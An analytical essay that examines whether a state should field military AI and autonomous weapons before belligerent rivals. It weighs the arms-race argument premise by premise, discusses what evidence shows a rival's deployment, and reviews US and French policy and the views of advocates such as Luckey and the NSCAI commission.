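# Should a state adopt military AI before its more belligerent rivals do? The arms-race argument and the evidence it needs

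## The question and the argument, step by step

Governments disagree about whether a state should adopt military AI before rivals who are readier to go to war. Suppose a government's intelligence service reports that a hostile neighbour, which has threatened the country before, is "investigating" AI weapons. The service knows of no prototype, purchase order or unit training to use them. The government must decide whether to issue AI weapons to its own troops.

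Some strategists would tell the government to go ahead, because a belligerent neighbour that gets AI weapons first may attack and may win. Others would wait for good evidence that the neighbour has issued them to its forces, since "investigating" them can mean anything from running a reading group to building a secret arsenal. Still others would refuse certain weapons whatever the neighbour does, above all those that select human targets by themselves. No treaty settles the question. The law of war applies to AI weapons as it does to any others, but the members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), who discuss autonomous weapons by consensus in Geneva, have not agreed on specific limits. Their review conference in November 2026 extended expert work on an instrument by two years but gave no mandate to negotiate a binding one, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous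 weapons regulation* (2026).

### What counts as military AI

Military AI is machine-learning software that armed forces use for anything from recommending targets to guiding weapons. A decision-support system recommends targets or actions to a human, who decides. One example is the Maven Smart System, which US Central Command used during Operation Epic Fury. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the United States and other countries have had several such weapons in service for decades, including the Phalanx, an automatic gun that American warships use to shoot at incoming missiles.

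Military AI and autonomous weapons overlap only in part. Maven is AI but not a weapon. The Phalanx, an autonomous weapon, went to sea in the 1980s, long before modern machine learning. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that some autonomous weapons use no AI and many military drones are not autonomous. The arms-race debate is mostly about the overlap, meaning drones and missiles whose software was trained on examples to recognize a tank and that can attack one without an operator's approval.

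American definitions of autonomous weapons depend on the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets rather than on how sophisticated the technology is, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Under the Pentagon's wording, which appears in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a weapon still counts as autonomous if its operator supervises it and can override it. The UN's expert group adopted its own working description in September 2026. It covers systems capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life and without intervention by the operator. Just before the adoption, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair recorded the understanding that the description applies to what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, and that a system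 still counts if people choose only a class of targets and leave it to find the individual ones.

This makes it hard to judge a rival from outside. Under a test of capability, a drone that its crews always steer by hand is an autonomous weapon if its software could finish the attack alone, and an observer can't tell that from a photograph. It can also be unclear what counts as part of the weapon. Aurel Sari points out in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the UN wording may cover loose networks, where one sensor finds the target, another device confirms it and a third fires, and where the combination changes from one attack to the next. So two governments could study the same rival and disagree in good faith about whether it has autonomous weapons.

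Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, argue in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026) that autonomy is a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. The degree is how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets, which depends on both the technology and how people choose to use it. People may use "autonomous weapon" to mean a cruise missile that can fly without GPS, a machine that decides on its own whom to kill, or many things in between. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz describes Ukrainian weapons that a person controls for most of the flight but that can continue to the target by themselves if jamming cuts the data link in the last kilometre.

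The claim that the rival has autonomous weapons is weak, since it was true of the United States forty years ago. To justify a response, a claim has to specify the degree of autonomy: what kinds of target the weapons can attack on their own, over how large an area, for how long, and with what chance for a person to call off the attack.

### Six stages of rival activity

News of a rival's activity can come from any of six stages: statement, research, test or display, procurement, fielding, and use in combat. Later stages are generally stronger evidence that the rival could use the weapon in a war.

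A statement is an official's announcement that the state wants such weapons or will have them. It is evidence of interest and sometimes of a plan, but it takes almost no effort to make, and governments have reasons both to exaggerate and to keep quiet. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported that the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. Kommersant's *Хегсет объявил о создании командования по развитию автономного оружия*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the command should be fully working in October 2027, so a foreign analyst could not take the announcement as evidence that the command was already fully working.

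Research means that engineers are working on the technology, and the neighbour's "investigating" is research at most. It shows that money and skilled people are going into a subject, but little about the purpose, since the same work on image recognition can serve a weapon, a defence against that weapon or a household product. Semafor's *Autonomous weapons need more guardrails as AI takes hold* says that its columnist's Chinese-made robot vacuum cleaner has nearly enough technology for an autonomous weapon, though not a good one.

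A test or display puts a prototype in front of witnesses. A successful test shows that the prototype worked at least once, under conditions the tester chose. A parade shows less, because the casing may be empty or a hidden pilot may be flying a drone that the announcer calls autonomous.

Procurement is the purchase of systems in quantity. It is harder to fake than a speech because it is expensive, but it doesn't show whether the weapons will arrive, whether they work or whether anybody can operate them. The Pentagon has faced this problem itself. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones, in which Hegseth said that acquiring, testing or delivering a system is not a success unless operators can use it lawfully and safely, with the necessary people, permissions and training. An intelligence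 service that counts a rival's contracts as capability is therefore using a laxer standard than the Pentagon uses for its own systems.

Fielding means issuing a working system to units that could use it in war. This is the stage that matters to a state that fears an attack next month. Evidence of fielding does not show how many systems there are, how often they fail, or whether crews leave the autonomous mode switched on.

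Use in combat removes most of the doubt that a working weapon exists, but public information does not always establish what role humans played, as A News observes. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, investigators found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage of a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. They also found software that appeared to have picked the specific target by visual recognition after operators sent the drone towards the station. The wreckage suggests that the software chose the target but does not prove it. One strike also does not show that ordinary units have the weapon, since an army at war can send a handful of prototypes to the front.

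The sequence fits hardware better than software, because factories and firing ranges are hard to hide. A drone that needs a pilot today may need none after a software update, with no new contract or delivery for outsiders to see. This is a serious problem for anyone who proposes waiting for proof, and it is worst with rivals that already own large fleets of suitable drones.

### The argument in numbered premises

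The arms-race argument is the claim that a state should adopt a weapon because a rival has it or will have it. For military AI and a belligerent rival, it runs like this:

1. The rival is more ready to use force than the state is.
2. The rival has fielded military AI, or will field it.
3. Being behind in military AI raises the risk that the state suffers an attack or a defeat.
4. Adopting military AI lowers that risk.
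5. Adopting costs less than it saves.

So the state should adopt military AI.

Premises 1 to 4 are empirical, and each could be true of one rival and false of another. Premise 5 combines empirical estimates of money, accidents, and lives lost and saved with a value judgement about how to weigh them against each other.

Premise 2 joins two claims that need different evidence. "Has fielded" can be checked by observation, while "will field" is a forecast. Because the premise joins them with "or", a speaker can defend the forecast with confidence that only the observation warrants. Premise 3 depends on the kind of AI. A lag in software that sorts satellite images would have different consequences from a lag in drones that can keep flying through jamming.

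Premise 4 does not follow from premise 3, although people often argue as if it did. A state can be in danger because it is behind and still gain nothing by adopting the same weapon. Its own version may not work. The best answer to an AI-guided drone may be a jammer, a net or a gun. Adopting the weapon may also push the rival to field something it would otherwise have left in the laboratory, in which case the opposite of premise 4 may be true.

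The sum in premise 5 includes the harms of waiting as well as those of adoption. Waiting can lead to deaths, and Hegseth's memorandum tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. People who would refuse some weapons outright object to the sum itself, since they think no benefit could make those weapons permissible. The argument therefore also needs the premise that only harms and benefits matter, which its defenders seldom state.

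The conclusion needs as much care, because "adopt" can mean three policies. A state may go first, fielding a weapon before any rival has it. The case for this depends on the forecast in premise 2 and on the belief that a lead's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A state may instead keep pace, fielding only what a rival has already fielded, and the case for this depends on observing that the rival has done so. Or it may match what it only suspects a rival of having. The case then depends on the evidence for the suspicion, which may be extensive or a single word in an intelligence summary.

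A government that adopts a weapon because it suspects a rival has one will generally say it is keeping pace. If the suspicion is false, it has gone first without making the case for doing so. The government with the hostile neighbour has evidence of research at most, so it has nothing yet to keep pace with. If it wants to field AI weapons now, it must either defend going first on the merits or give grounds for thinking that a neighbour described as "investigating" is hiding an arsenal. Keeping pace also means matching the same kind of system. A neighbour's use of software that recommends targets to its generals is not in itself a reason to field a weapon that attacks without approval.

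### Belligerence and deployment

The neighbour's record of threats and invasions is evidence about its intent to use force, so it bears on premise 1. It is weak evidence on premise 2, which concerns whether the neighbour has fielded military AI, because the record would look mostly the same if it had not. A belligerent state without AI weapons also masses troops on borders and makes threatening speeches, using the artillery and aircraft it has. The neighbour's hostility therefore can't supply the missing evidence for premise 2, though many people think it shows that the state must be building such weapons.

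Belligerence may make a state somewhat more likely to field new weapons, since a government that expects to fight has more reason to spend on them. But it is a weak sign, because fielding also depends on engineers, money and a military need, and peaceable states can have all of these. For example, a state with no interest in conquest may still want the Patriot or the Phalanx to shoot down incoming missiles.

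A neighbour's belligerence matters because, if it has the weapons, its readiness to use them makes a mistaken delay more dangerous. A state may reasonably act on weaker evidence when waiting is more dangerous, though how much weaker has to be calculated. But it is a mistake to also treat the neighbour's hostility as proof that it has the weapons.

The neighbour may also hold a version of premise 1. In a security dilemma, one state's defensive arming makes other states less secure, so they arm too. Even if each government wants only safety, all of them can end up in more danger than if none had armed.

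Rivals face the same difficulty in judging US intentions. American officials often cite a rule that a human must approve every use of an autonomous weapon, but Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that US policy contains no such rule. A planner in a rival capital who reads that, and then hears a speech announcing an Autonomous Warfare Command, has grounds for alarm whatever Washington intends. Similarly, if the government with the hostile neighbour issues AI weapons to its troops because of one report that the neighbour is "investigating" military AI, the neighbour's intelligence service will soon have evidence of fielding, which is much stronger evidence than the government had when it decided.

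## The case for adopting first

The government with the hostile neighbour could still field AI weapons now if it can justify going first. The people who argue for going first at length are mostly Americans with China and Russia in mind, so they argue from the position of the world's strongest military power. Some of their arguments apply better to a small state under threat than to the United States.

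### What the advocates argue

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), fifteen commissioners chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned the US president and Congress in its *Final Report* that American forces could lose their technical advantage within a decade unless they adopted AI faster. The commission argued that drone swarms, missiles and cyberattacks would come too quickly for human operators to stop unaided, and that fighting without AI against an enemy who operates at machine speed was "an invitation to disaster".

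In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, NSCAI also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons and gave three reasons. States had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. Nobody could check compliance, because few states would let inspectors read the code inside their weapons at short notice. Russia and China would probably violate a ban, so it would restrain only the countries that complied. The first objection is weaker now that the UN's expert group has a working description, but the second is still strong. Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, calls reliable verification nearly impossible because a state can easily hide or falsify software and training data.

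A government can oppose a ban because it thinks a treaty would be useless, and still wait until a rival fields military AI. The commission argued for going first by claiming that advances in AI build on one another and give "significant first-mover advantages", which would make a late start harder to recover from every year. It mostly assumed that military leads last, but whether they do is an empirical question.

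The US Defense Department, now called the Department of War (2026), went further in the AI strategy that Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026. He told commanders that military AI is a race in which speed wins, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a system does what its users want. He also told commanders to weigh risks as if the country were at war, and wanted the newest commercial AI models in service within 30 days of their public release.

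Hegseth compares two risks without estimating either. In the public text he names no rival country or weapon that a rival has fielded, though the strategy has classified annexes. He describes the United States as already ahead and wants it to "build on its lead", so his policy aims to extend a lead rather than keep pace. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department now measures success by how fast it adopts technology rather than how well it works. That is a little unfair, because Hegseth also ordered measures of "mission impact", but he wants the monthly reports on the main projects to show speed.

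In *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III* (2025), Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, imagines two versions of a surprise Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the first, the United States uses up its precision munitions in eight days and Taiwan falls within weeks. In the second, autonomous drones that allies have already stationed nearby take off within seconds and stop the invasion before any Chinese soldier lands. This outcome depends on having the drones in place beforehand. China has far more ships, shipyards and troops, and Luckey thinks AI is the only way for the United States to offset those numbers.

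Ferguson, who invests in technology companies and directs documentaries, also urges rapid adoption, but for different reasons. He argues that weapons without crews can be smaller, faster, cheaper and disposable, and that AI has to direct them because no human staff could direct hundreds of thousands a day. He expects China to gain most, because it dominates drone manufacturing, and he thinks the United States is badly unprepared. Hegseth, by contrast, urges speed on the grounds that America is ahead. They are partly talking about different things, since Ferguson agrees that America is strong in AI itself and worries about its drones. Still, a government should be suspicious of advice to hurry if the advice is the same whether it is ahead or behind.

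Ferguson and the commission both hold that only AI can stop an attack by AI. A critic in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, replied that an army can jam the links that drones depend on, camouflage its vehicles against image recognition, or use tactics that the enemy's software wasn't trained on. The point about jamming is weaker now, because some drones, like the Ukrainian ones that Horowitz described, no longer need a link to finish an attack. But even if Ferguson is right, his claim supports having AI-guided defences, such as interceptors, ready before an attack, not being first with AI weapons that hunt tanks or soldiers.

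Some of the advocates' case doesn't depend on what rivals do. The commission said that misidentified targets are the leading cause of accidental attacks and that better image recognition could reduce them. Luckey asks what is so moral about a mine that can't tell a school bus from Russian armour. Robert Work, the commission's vice-chair and a former deputy defence secretary, had already called exploring AI weapons a "moral imperative", according to The Next Web (2021). Noel Sharkey of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots instead expected "grave violations of international law", as he told BBC News in *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats*. A rival's arsenal has no effect on how accurate a state's own AI weapons are, so if Luckey is right about accuracy, the state should adopt them even if it has no enemies.

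### Why waiting might be too late

In Luckey's invasion scenario, missiles hit air bases before Taiwan can fire a shot. In a war like that, the defender learns what the attacker has fielded only when the attack comes. A state planning a surprise attack has a strong reason to leave its drones' autonomous mode off until then. So a government that waits for evidence of fielding may not get it until the first strike, which could destroy the bases and factories it planned to respond with.

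This is probably the advocates' best argument, and it is strongest for a state likely to be attacked first. Other states may get their evidence from a war they are not fighting. Governments that Russia has not attacked, for example, could learn about its drone software from the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia. An attacker also cannot hide everything, since an invasion of Taiwan would need a fleet of landing ships that satellites can see.

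A neighbour's secrecy doesn't prove that it has the weapons. If a hidden arsenal would leave no trace, the government learns nothing from finding none. It is left with what it believed before it looked, which in this case comes from one report of "investigating".

Another reason not to wait is that issuing a weapon is quicker than learning to fight with it. The NSCAI commissioners thought that American forces would be at a disadvantage even with the right technology without the right "concepts and operations" for using it. Luckey told the Hoover Institution (2026) that a navy redesigned around automation would need about five years to start being useful and about ten to do "the really interesting things". He said that replacing the Tomahawk missile with something cheaper would take a few years, after which the forces would have to train people on it and find its faults.

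The years a late adopter spends learning to use a weapon count for less than they seem to, because the rival's units have to learn too. Suppose a rival issues a weapon in 2030 and any army needs three years to master it. The rival is ready in 2033. The state notices after one year and takes two more to build its own version, so it issues the weapon in 2033 and is ready in 2036. Both sides spend the same time learning, so the state is behind only by the three years it took to notice and build. The harm the state suffers from having to catch up is its delay loss, which in this example depends on how good its intelligence and factories are.

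The learning time matters again if the rival learns faster, and armies learn fastest in war. Ferguson reports that Ukrainian drone makers, who work directly with front-line units, now revise their products in weeks. A peacetime army that fields early can learn only from exercises, so it gains less from the head start than the advocates suggest. Luckey also weakens his own case when he boasts of Anduril's speed. Its autonomous fighter first flew 556 days after the company signed the contract. A first flight comes long before fielding, but the faster a state can build, the less it loses by waiting to see whether it needs the weapon.

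### Deterrence and bargaining

Luckey says that Anduril promotes peace by "making sure our adversaries know they can't compete". He reasons that countries go to war only when they disagree about who would win, so a state whose weapons make an attacker's defeat obvious won't be attacked. Putin, for example, invaded Ukraine because he thought he would win.

Taken literally, this theory favours any clear lead, whoever has it. If everyone could see that China would win, Taiwan might surrender without a fight. Luckey doesn't want that kind of peace, so he also has to argue that the right side should be ahead.

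The lead must also be visible to deter anyone, which fits awkwardly with the argument about hidden software. Both can be true if attackers hide their weapons while defenders display theirs. But a rival who believes the display may respond by building more weapons of its own. In September 2025 China paraded drones that could fly into battle alongside fighter jets. According to *Mutually automated destruction* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Indian Express, American officials then pressed their own companies to do more, and Anduril began making similar drones three months ahead of schedule.

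AI could also make the winner harder to predict, which on Luckey's theory makes war more likely. His interviewer at the Hoover Institution raised Henry Kissinger's worry that nobody can tell what will happen when AI fighter planes on both sides meet. Luckey answered that engineers can write aircraft software that responds the same way every time. But a general in Beijing who has never seen the code would still have to guess how the fight would go.

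Luckey has also described the buildup differently. In February 2026 he said, according to the Indian Express, that Russia, China and the United States were all building AI arms as a deterrent and for "mutually assured destruction". In its Cold War sense, that means each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Neither side has to be ahead for this to hold, and a large enough lead could undermine it. On this account, then, a state should aim to keep pace with its rivals.

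Advocates may also hope that a lead will help in negotiations, since a state with a weapon can offer to limit it. The commission wanted the United States to use its technical and military strength to shape international standards for AI weapons, and to press Russia and China to promise that only humans will authorize the use of nuclear weapons. But it thought that Russian and Chinese promises on autonomous weapons would be empty. If it was right, even a huge lead couldn't secure a reliable promise about those weapons.

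A lead could still help a state secure promises that are useful even without inspections. The commissioners thought a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches was one of these, because a state that believes its rival does so has less reason to automate its own launches. The United States and China made a nonbinding pledge of this kind in 2024. In *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* (2017), Kyle Bogosian, an army veteran who opposes a ban, doubts that negotiation can do much more. He reads the research as mixed and thinks arms control seems to work only for weapons that aren't vital to security. If so, a rival is least likely to bargain away the weapons in which a lead matters most.

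### Is a peaceful state's lead safe?

Luckey says that authoritarian regimes will lead in military AI if the United States does not, and that they won't care about American ethical norms. Other companies make a similar argument about democracies in general. A critic in Just Security quotes the European firm Helsing, whose stated mission is "artificial intelligence to serve our democracies", and David Ulevitch of the venture capital firm a16z, who said that "democracy demands a sword". The sensible idea behind these slogans is that if one of two states will be ahead, the world is safer when the leader is the one that doesn't want to attack.

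The case for adopting first depends on the state remaining less belligerent than its rivals for as long as it has the weapons. Governments change, and each new one inherits its predecessor's arsenal. A lead in military AI can also make a state more belligerent, because it loses fewer soldiers when it sends machines and may therefore fight more often.

Bogosian tried to work out when battlefield robots would increase total deaths. Assuming that half of those who die in wars are civilians, he found that robots would do so only if governments count the difference between losing soldiers and losing equivalent machines as more than a third of the total cost of a war. He thought total deaths could rise or fall, with better results in wars of national security than in foreign interventions. This is not very reassuring about a democracy that often intervenes abroad and whose voters are strongly averse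 to military deaths.

The commission trusted an American lead mainly because of American procedures. A Pentagon directive requires senior officials to approve lethal autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The commissioners found little evidence that Russia or China had equivalent procedures, partly because neither country had published any. A lack of published procedures is weak evidence that none exist, as the commissioners partly acknowledged when they wrote that such processes in those countries are secret "if they exist at all".

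Since then the American procedures have come under pressure. In the January 2026 strategy Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". He also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The directive on autonomous weapons is department policy, so the board seems able to waive it. The commissioners had warned that competition could push states to field untested systems. If the United States loosens its procedures to move faster, the commissioners have less reason to think its lead is safe.

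The critic in Just Security sees the same problem in the companies' talk of democracy. Vetting, audits and public debate take time, and dictators can skip them. A democracy that skips them to stay ahead gives up part of what was supposed to make its lead safer.

### An argument every side can use

Russia and China have their own versions of this argument. The Indian Express quotes Putin as saying in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", and Xi Jinping as saying in 2024 that technology would be the "main battleground" of geopolitical competition. In 2014, Russian planners set a goal of making 30% of the country's combat power autonomous by 2025.

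Each side also sees the other as the threat. Moscow presented its invasion of Ukraine as a defence against NATO. Luckey thinks the weapons he supplies to Taiwan prevent a war, but Beijing treats supplying them as a hostile act and, he says, has sanctioned him for it as a "radical separatist terrorist". The two sides also disagree about restraint. A Chinese embassy spokesman told the New York Times that China had proposed international frameworks for military AI and wanted "a prudent and responsible attitude" to it. Luckey thinks that adversaries are running a "shadow campaign" at the UN to trick Western countries into giving up AI weapons, according to Gizmodo's *I'm a Propagandist*.

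The obvious objection is that any state could make the same argument. A Chinese planner could give Luckey's talk with the names reversed, starting with an American surprise attack and ending with Chinese drones defeating it. If each government may adopt first because it thinks its rival is more belligerent, the result is the race that each says it wants to avoid. The argument also gives a government no way to tell whether it is the peaceful state or the one that others should fear.

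Defenders can reply that states have different public records of using force, whatever each government believes about itself. A state that invades its neighbours can't claim the peaceful state's privilege by calling them aggressors. This is a good reply, and in some cases it settles the matter. Russia fought Georgia in 2008, seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Ukraine, Estonia and Finland have done nothing similar to Russia, so they can call Russia the more belligerent side without relying on their good opinion of themselves.

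The reply is much weaker when applied to the United States and China, the case most of the advocates care about, because China is the more peaceful of the two on a simple count of recent wars. The United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003, and it attacked Iran in 2026. China, as Ferguson notes, has not fought a war since 1979, when it invaded Vietnam.

A simple count of wars is crude. It groups an invasion with a war fought to rescue an ally, and it leaves out threats, such as those China has made against Taiwan for decades. A country may also stay out of wars because it is weak and start them once it is strong. Luckey says that China is building "one military with one purpose", to take Taiwan. He may be right, but that is a forecast, and the reply was supposed to rest on what states have already done. Taiwan can make the argument more easily than Washington can, because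 China threatens it and it has no recent invasions of its own to explain.

The two tests can conflict. Hegseth lists data from two decades of military and intelligence operations among the American advantages that "no other military can replicate", and Ferguson thinks China's lack of such data is a serious weakness. If combat data makes military AI better, the states with the longest records of fighting will tend to be ahead, even though they have the weakest claim that their lead is safe.

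### Who profits from the argument

Many of the people making this argument would make money if governments accepted it. Peter Robinson, who interviewed Luckey for the Hoover Institution, put Anduril's value at around $60 billion. According to Information Age's *US urged to ignore AI weapons ban*, the commission included Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle, and Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services. Ferguson discloses that he owns shares in Nvidia and Microsoft and has invested in six AI venture funds. Inkstick adds that the US Army recently gave Salesforce a ten-year AI contract worth $5.6 billion. The critic in Just Security thinks the companies aim their talk of democracy at the lawmakers who control military budgets.

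The usual answer is that a seller's interest doesn't make a claim false, and this is correct. Bogosian disclosed that he was starting a research proposal for the US Army and said his views had not changed. Luckey was blunter, telling Robinson's audience to take what he says "with a pound of salt" and to ask the people in the military whose job is to use these weapons.

A speaker's financial interest matters more the more the listener has to rely on the speaker's word. Anyone can check whether an inspector could tell an autonomous drone from a piloted one, and the answer is the same even if the person asking owns shares in a drone company. Claims about performance are harder to check because the companies often hold the data. Just Security's critic gives the example of Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, who suggested that software was giving Ukraine an edge but released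 no figures. A government should discount a claim like that until someone without a stake in it has seen the numbers.

Luckey's advice to ask the military users is reasonable for one part of the question. The US Air Force unit that flies Anduril's autonomous fighter can judge whether it works and how long crews need to learn it. But the unit can't judge better than anyone else whether China will attack if the United States waits, and the case for going first depends heavily on that.

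## The case for waiting until rivals have deployed

People who would wait argue for the deployment condition, under which a state should field a kind of military AI only if it has good evidence that a rival has fielded it. They can accept that China, or the hostile neighbour, is dangerous, but they object to treating a rival's hostility and research as if they were weapons. The government with one report of a rival "investigating" AI weapons could still study such weapons, prepare defences against them and even design its own, but it couldn't issue them to its troops.

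Good evidence can fall short of proof. How strong it must be depends on how much harm a mistake in each direction would do, which a later section calculates. Like keeping pace, the rule applies to one kind of system at a time.

### Why research isn't enough

Research on military AI is very common. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the Pentagon alone is building more than 300 projects with AI. A foreign analyst who assumed that each was a weapon on its way to the troops would be badly wrong. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, examined ten of the projects and found some still in their early stages.

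Research is also cheap compared with fielding, and states often abandon it. The US Air Force, for example, spent years developing LOCAAS, a small winged munition meant to find and attack vehicles by itself, but never fielded it. A state may also study a weapon and decide against it. The report of the research that reaches the government would look much the same in all these cases.

The drawbacks of fielding a weapon are much more certain than the benefits. The state has to buy it, train crews and keep checking that the software still works, and it accepts some risk of accidents. Six of the ten officials whom the watchdog surveyed said their teams had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the systems after deployment. The six teams may have found risks because they looked more carefully than the other four, but the three officials'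 ignorance about monitoring is harder to excuse.

If a state fields a weapon to match a rival's, it benefits only if the rival has that weapon or soon will. Otherwise, the state has paid for nothing and may have given the rival a reason to field the weapon too.

The best argument for waiting until rivals have deployed is that the rule does no harm when every state follows it. This matters because any state can use the case for adopting first. Suppose that six hostile states are researching an AI weapon and none has fielded it. If suspicion is enough to justify fielding it, each state can point to the other five, and all six may field it at once. Each then has real evidence that the others have the weapon, so a decision based only on suspicion looks wise a year later. If all six instead wait for a rival to deploy, none of them goes first, and they can continue their research indefinitely without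 anyone fielding the weapon.

Waiting until rivals have deployed works only if states rarely make mistakes about what their rivals have fielded. Suppose six states each judge once a year whether each of the other five has fielded military AI, which makes thirty judgements a year. If each judgement has a 1% chance of mistaking research for fielding, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 26%. If the chance of a mistake is 10%, the chance of a false alarm is about 96%. The true figures would differ because intelligence services share reports and copy each other's errors. One false alarm can be enough to end the waiting, because a state that responds by fielding its own system gives the other five real evidence of fielding. States therefore need good evidence, and they need to check an alarm before acting on it.

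### Where the rule is too strict

Taken literally, the deployment condition would have required Ukraine to wait until Russia had fielded drones that can finish an attack alone before fielding its own. That would be absurd, because Ukraine uses these drones to overcome Russian jamming, which would be just as good a reason if Russia had no AI. The same problem arises with Luckey's plan for Taiwan, which is to use autonomous drones to sink an invasion fleet whether or not the fleet has any.

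Defenders of the condition can limit it to the arms-race argument, so that a state may not field a weapon *because a rival has it* without good evidence that the rival has it. A state with another reason, such as jamming or a shortage of soldiers, has to defend the weapon on that ground and show that it works, that its commanders can control it and that nothing safer would do the job.

This narrower rule is more plausible but forbids less, because governments that want the weapon can usually find another reason for it. Under the rule, governments must still state that reason, and the fact that a rival is investigating the weapon no longer counts as one.

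### How near real policies come

Neither the United States nor France follows the deployment condition, though both have policies that resemble parts of it.

In 2015 and 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, warned that America might face competitors more willing than it was to delegate decisions to machines, and that it would then have to decide how to compete. He made American policy depend partly on what rivals did, as the condition of waiting until they have deployed does. But he was worried about a rival's willingness to delegate, and a government can be willing for years before it has a working weapon. He also left open how the United States would respond.

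American planners have since lowered the threshold for adopting autonomous systems. A Bloomberg report published by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The planners wrote that the speed of future warfare and "our adversaries' own advances in AI" may require American forces "to adopt completely autonomous systems". An advance could be a laboratory result rather than a deployed weapon, and the speed of warfare could justify adoption even if no rival had advanced. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

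The main American rule on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter issued in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Department of Defense published the latest revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in January 2023. The directive requires the two rounds of senior approval that reassured the NSCAI commissioners, and three officials must agree each time. In the second round, before fielding, they check that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that testers have tried the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks, such as the Phalanx, can skip these reviews if their targets are objects rather than people.

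None of these checks depends on what a rival has. The directive is looser than the deployment condition because a weapon can pass when no other country has anything like it, and stricter because a weapon can fail even if a rival has one. A rival's conduct could matter through one exception, which lets the deputy secretary waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define that phrase, so an official could justify a waiver by citing a rival's fielded weapons or a single worrying report.

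Like the condition, the directive treats fielding as a separate step, which it defines as making a weapon available for operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". If the Pentagon can tell its own experiments from its fielded weapons, it can reasonably try to do the same for China's.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new text by early December. Trump wrote that competitors had "continued to develop and deploy" AI and autonomous technologies. The condition requires deployment, and this is at least a claim of it, but the public text names no country, system or unit, and it groups intelligence software with military technology of every kind. Trump also wants a "decisive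 and enduring AI advantage", which would require more than keeping pace with rivals.

On 1 October 2026 the US Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the service to speed up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles, long-range weapons and other systems by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A state that followed the deployment condition would make such an order depend on what a rival had done.

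France has taken a firmer position on a smaller group of weapons. In April 2021 the armed forces ministry's ethics committee, the Comité d'éthique de la défense, published its *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux*. The committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, meaning those that can change their own rules for using lethal force beyond the limits originally set. According to ActuIA, the ministry responded that it condemned any wish to develop, use or export them.

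The committee did not extend this refusal to lethal weapons that keep some human control. SDQuébec (2021) explains that these may identify, classify and engage targets by themselves within a limited area and time and under set conditions, as long as a human can take back control as a last resort. Many of them would still count as autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's broader definition. The committee wanted commanders to remain responsible for these weapons, and it also wanted risk analysis, legal checks, training and technical certification, but it did not make any of this depend on what weapons a rival had.

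So France's position differs from the deployment condition. France would refuse some weapons even with evidence that Russia had fielded them, and it can adopt the much larger group it allows without waiting for Russia. The committee comes closest to the condition in advising that research continue, even on the weapons it rejected, to "know the threat".

### What a waiting state can do in the meantime

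Research of this kind is part of a hedge, in which a state also develops countermeasures and production capacity so that it could field military AI sooner, without fielding it now. Two French deputies, Claude de Ganay and Fabien Gouttefarde, argued for something similar in 2020. According to SDQuébec's *Mission d'information parlementaire sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes (SALA)* (2020), they thought France would risk strategic decline if it did no research and development, even though it had promised not to deploy fully autonomous weapons.

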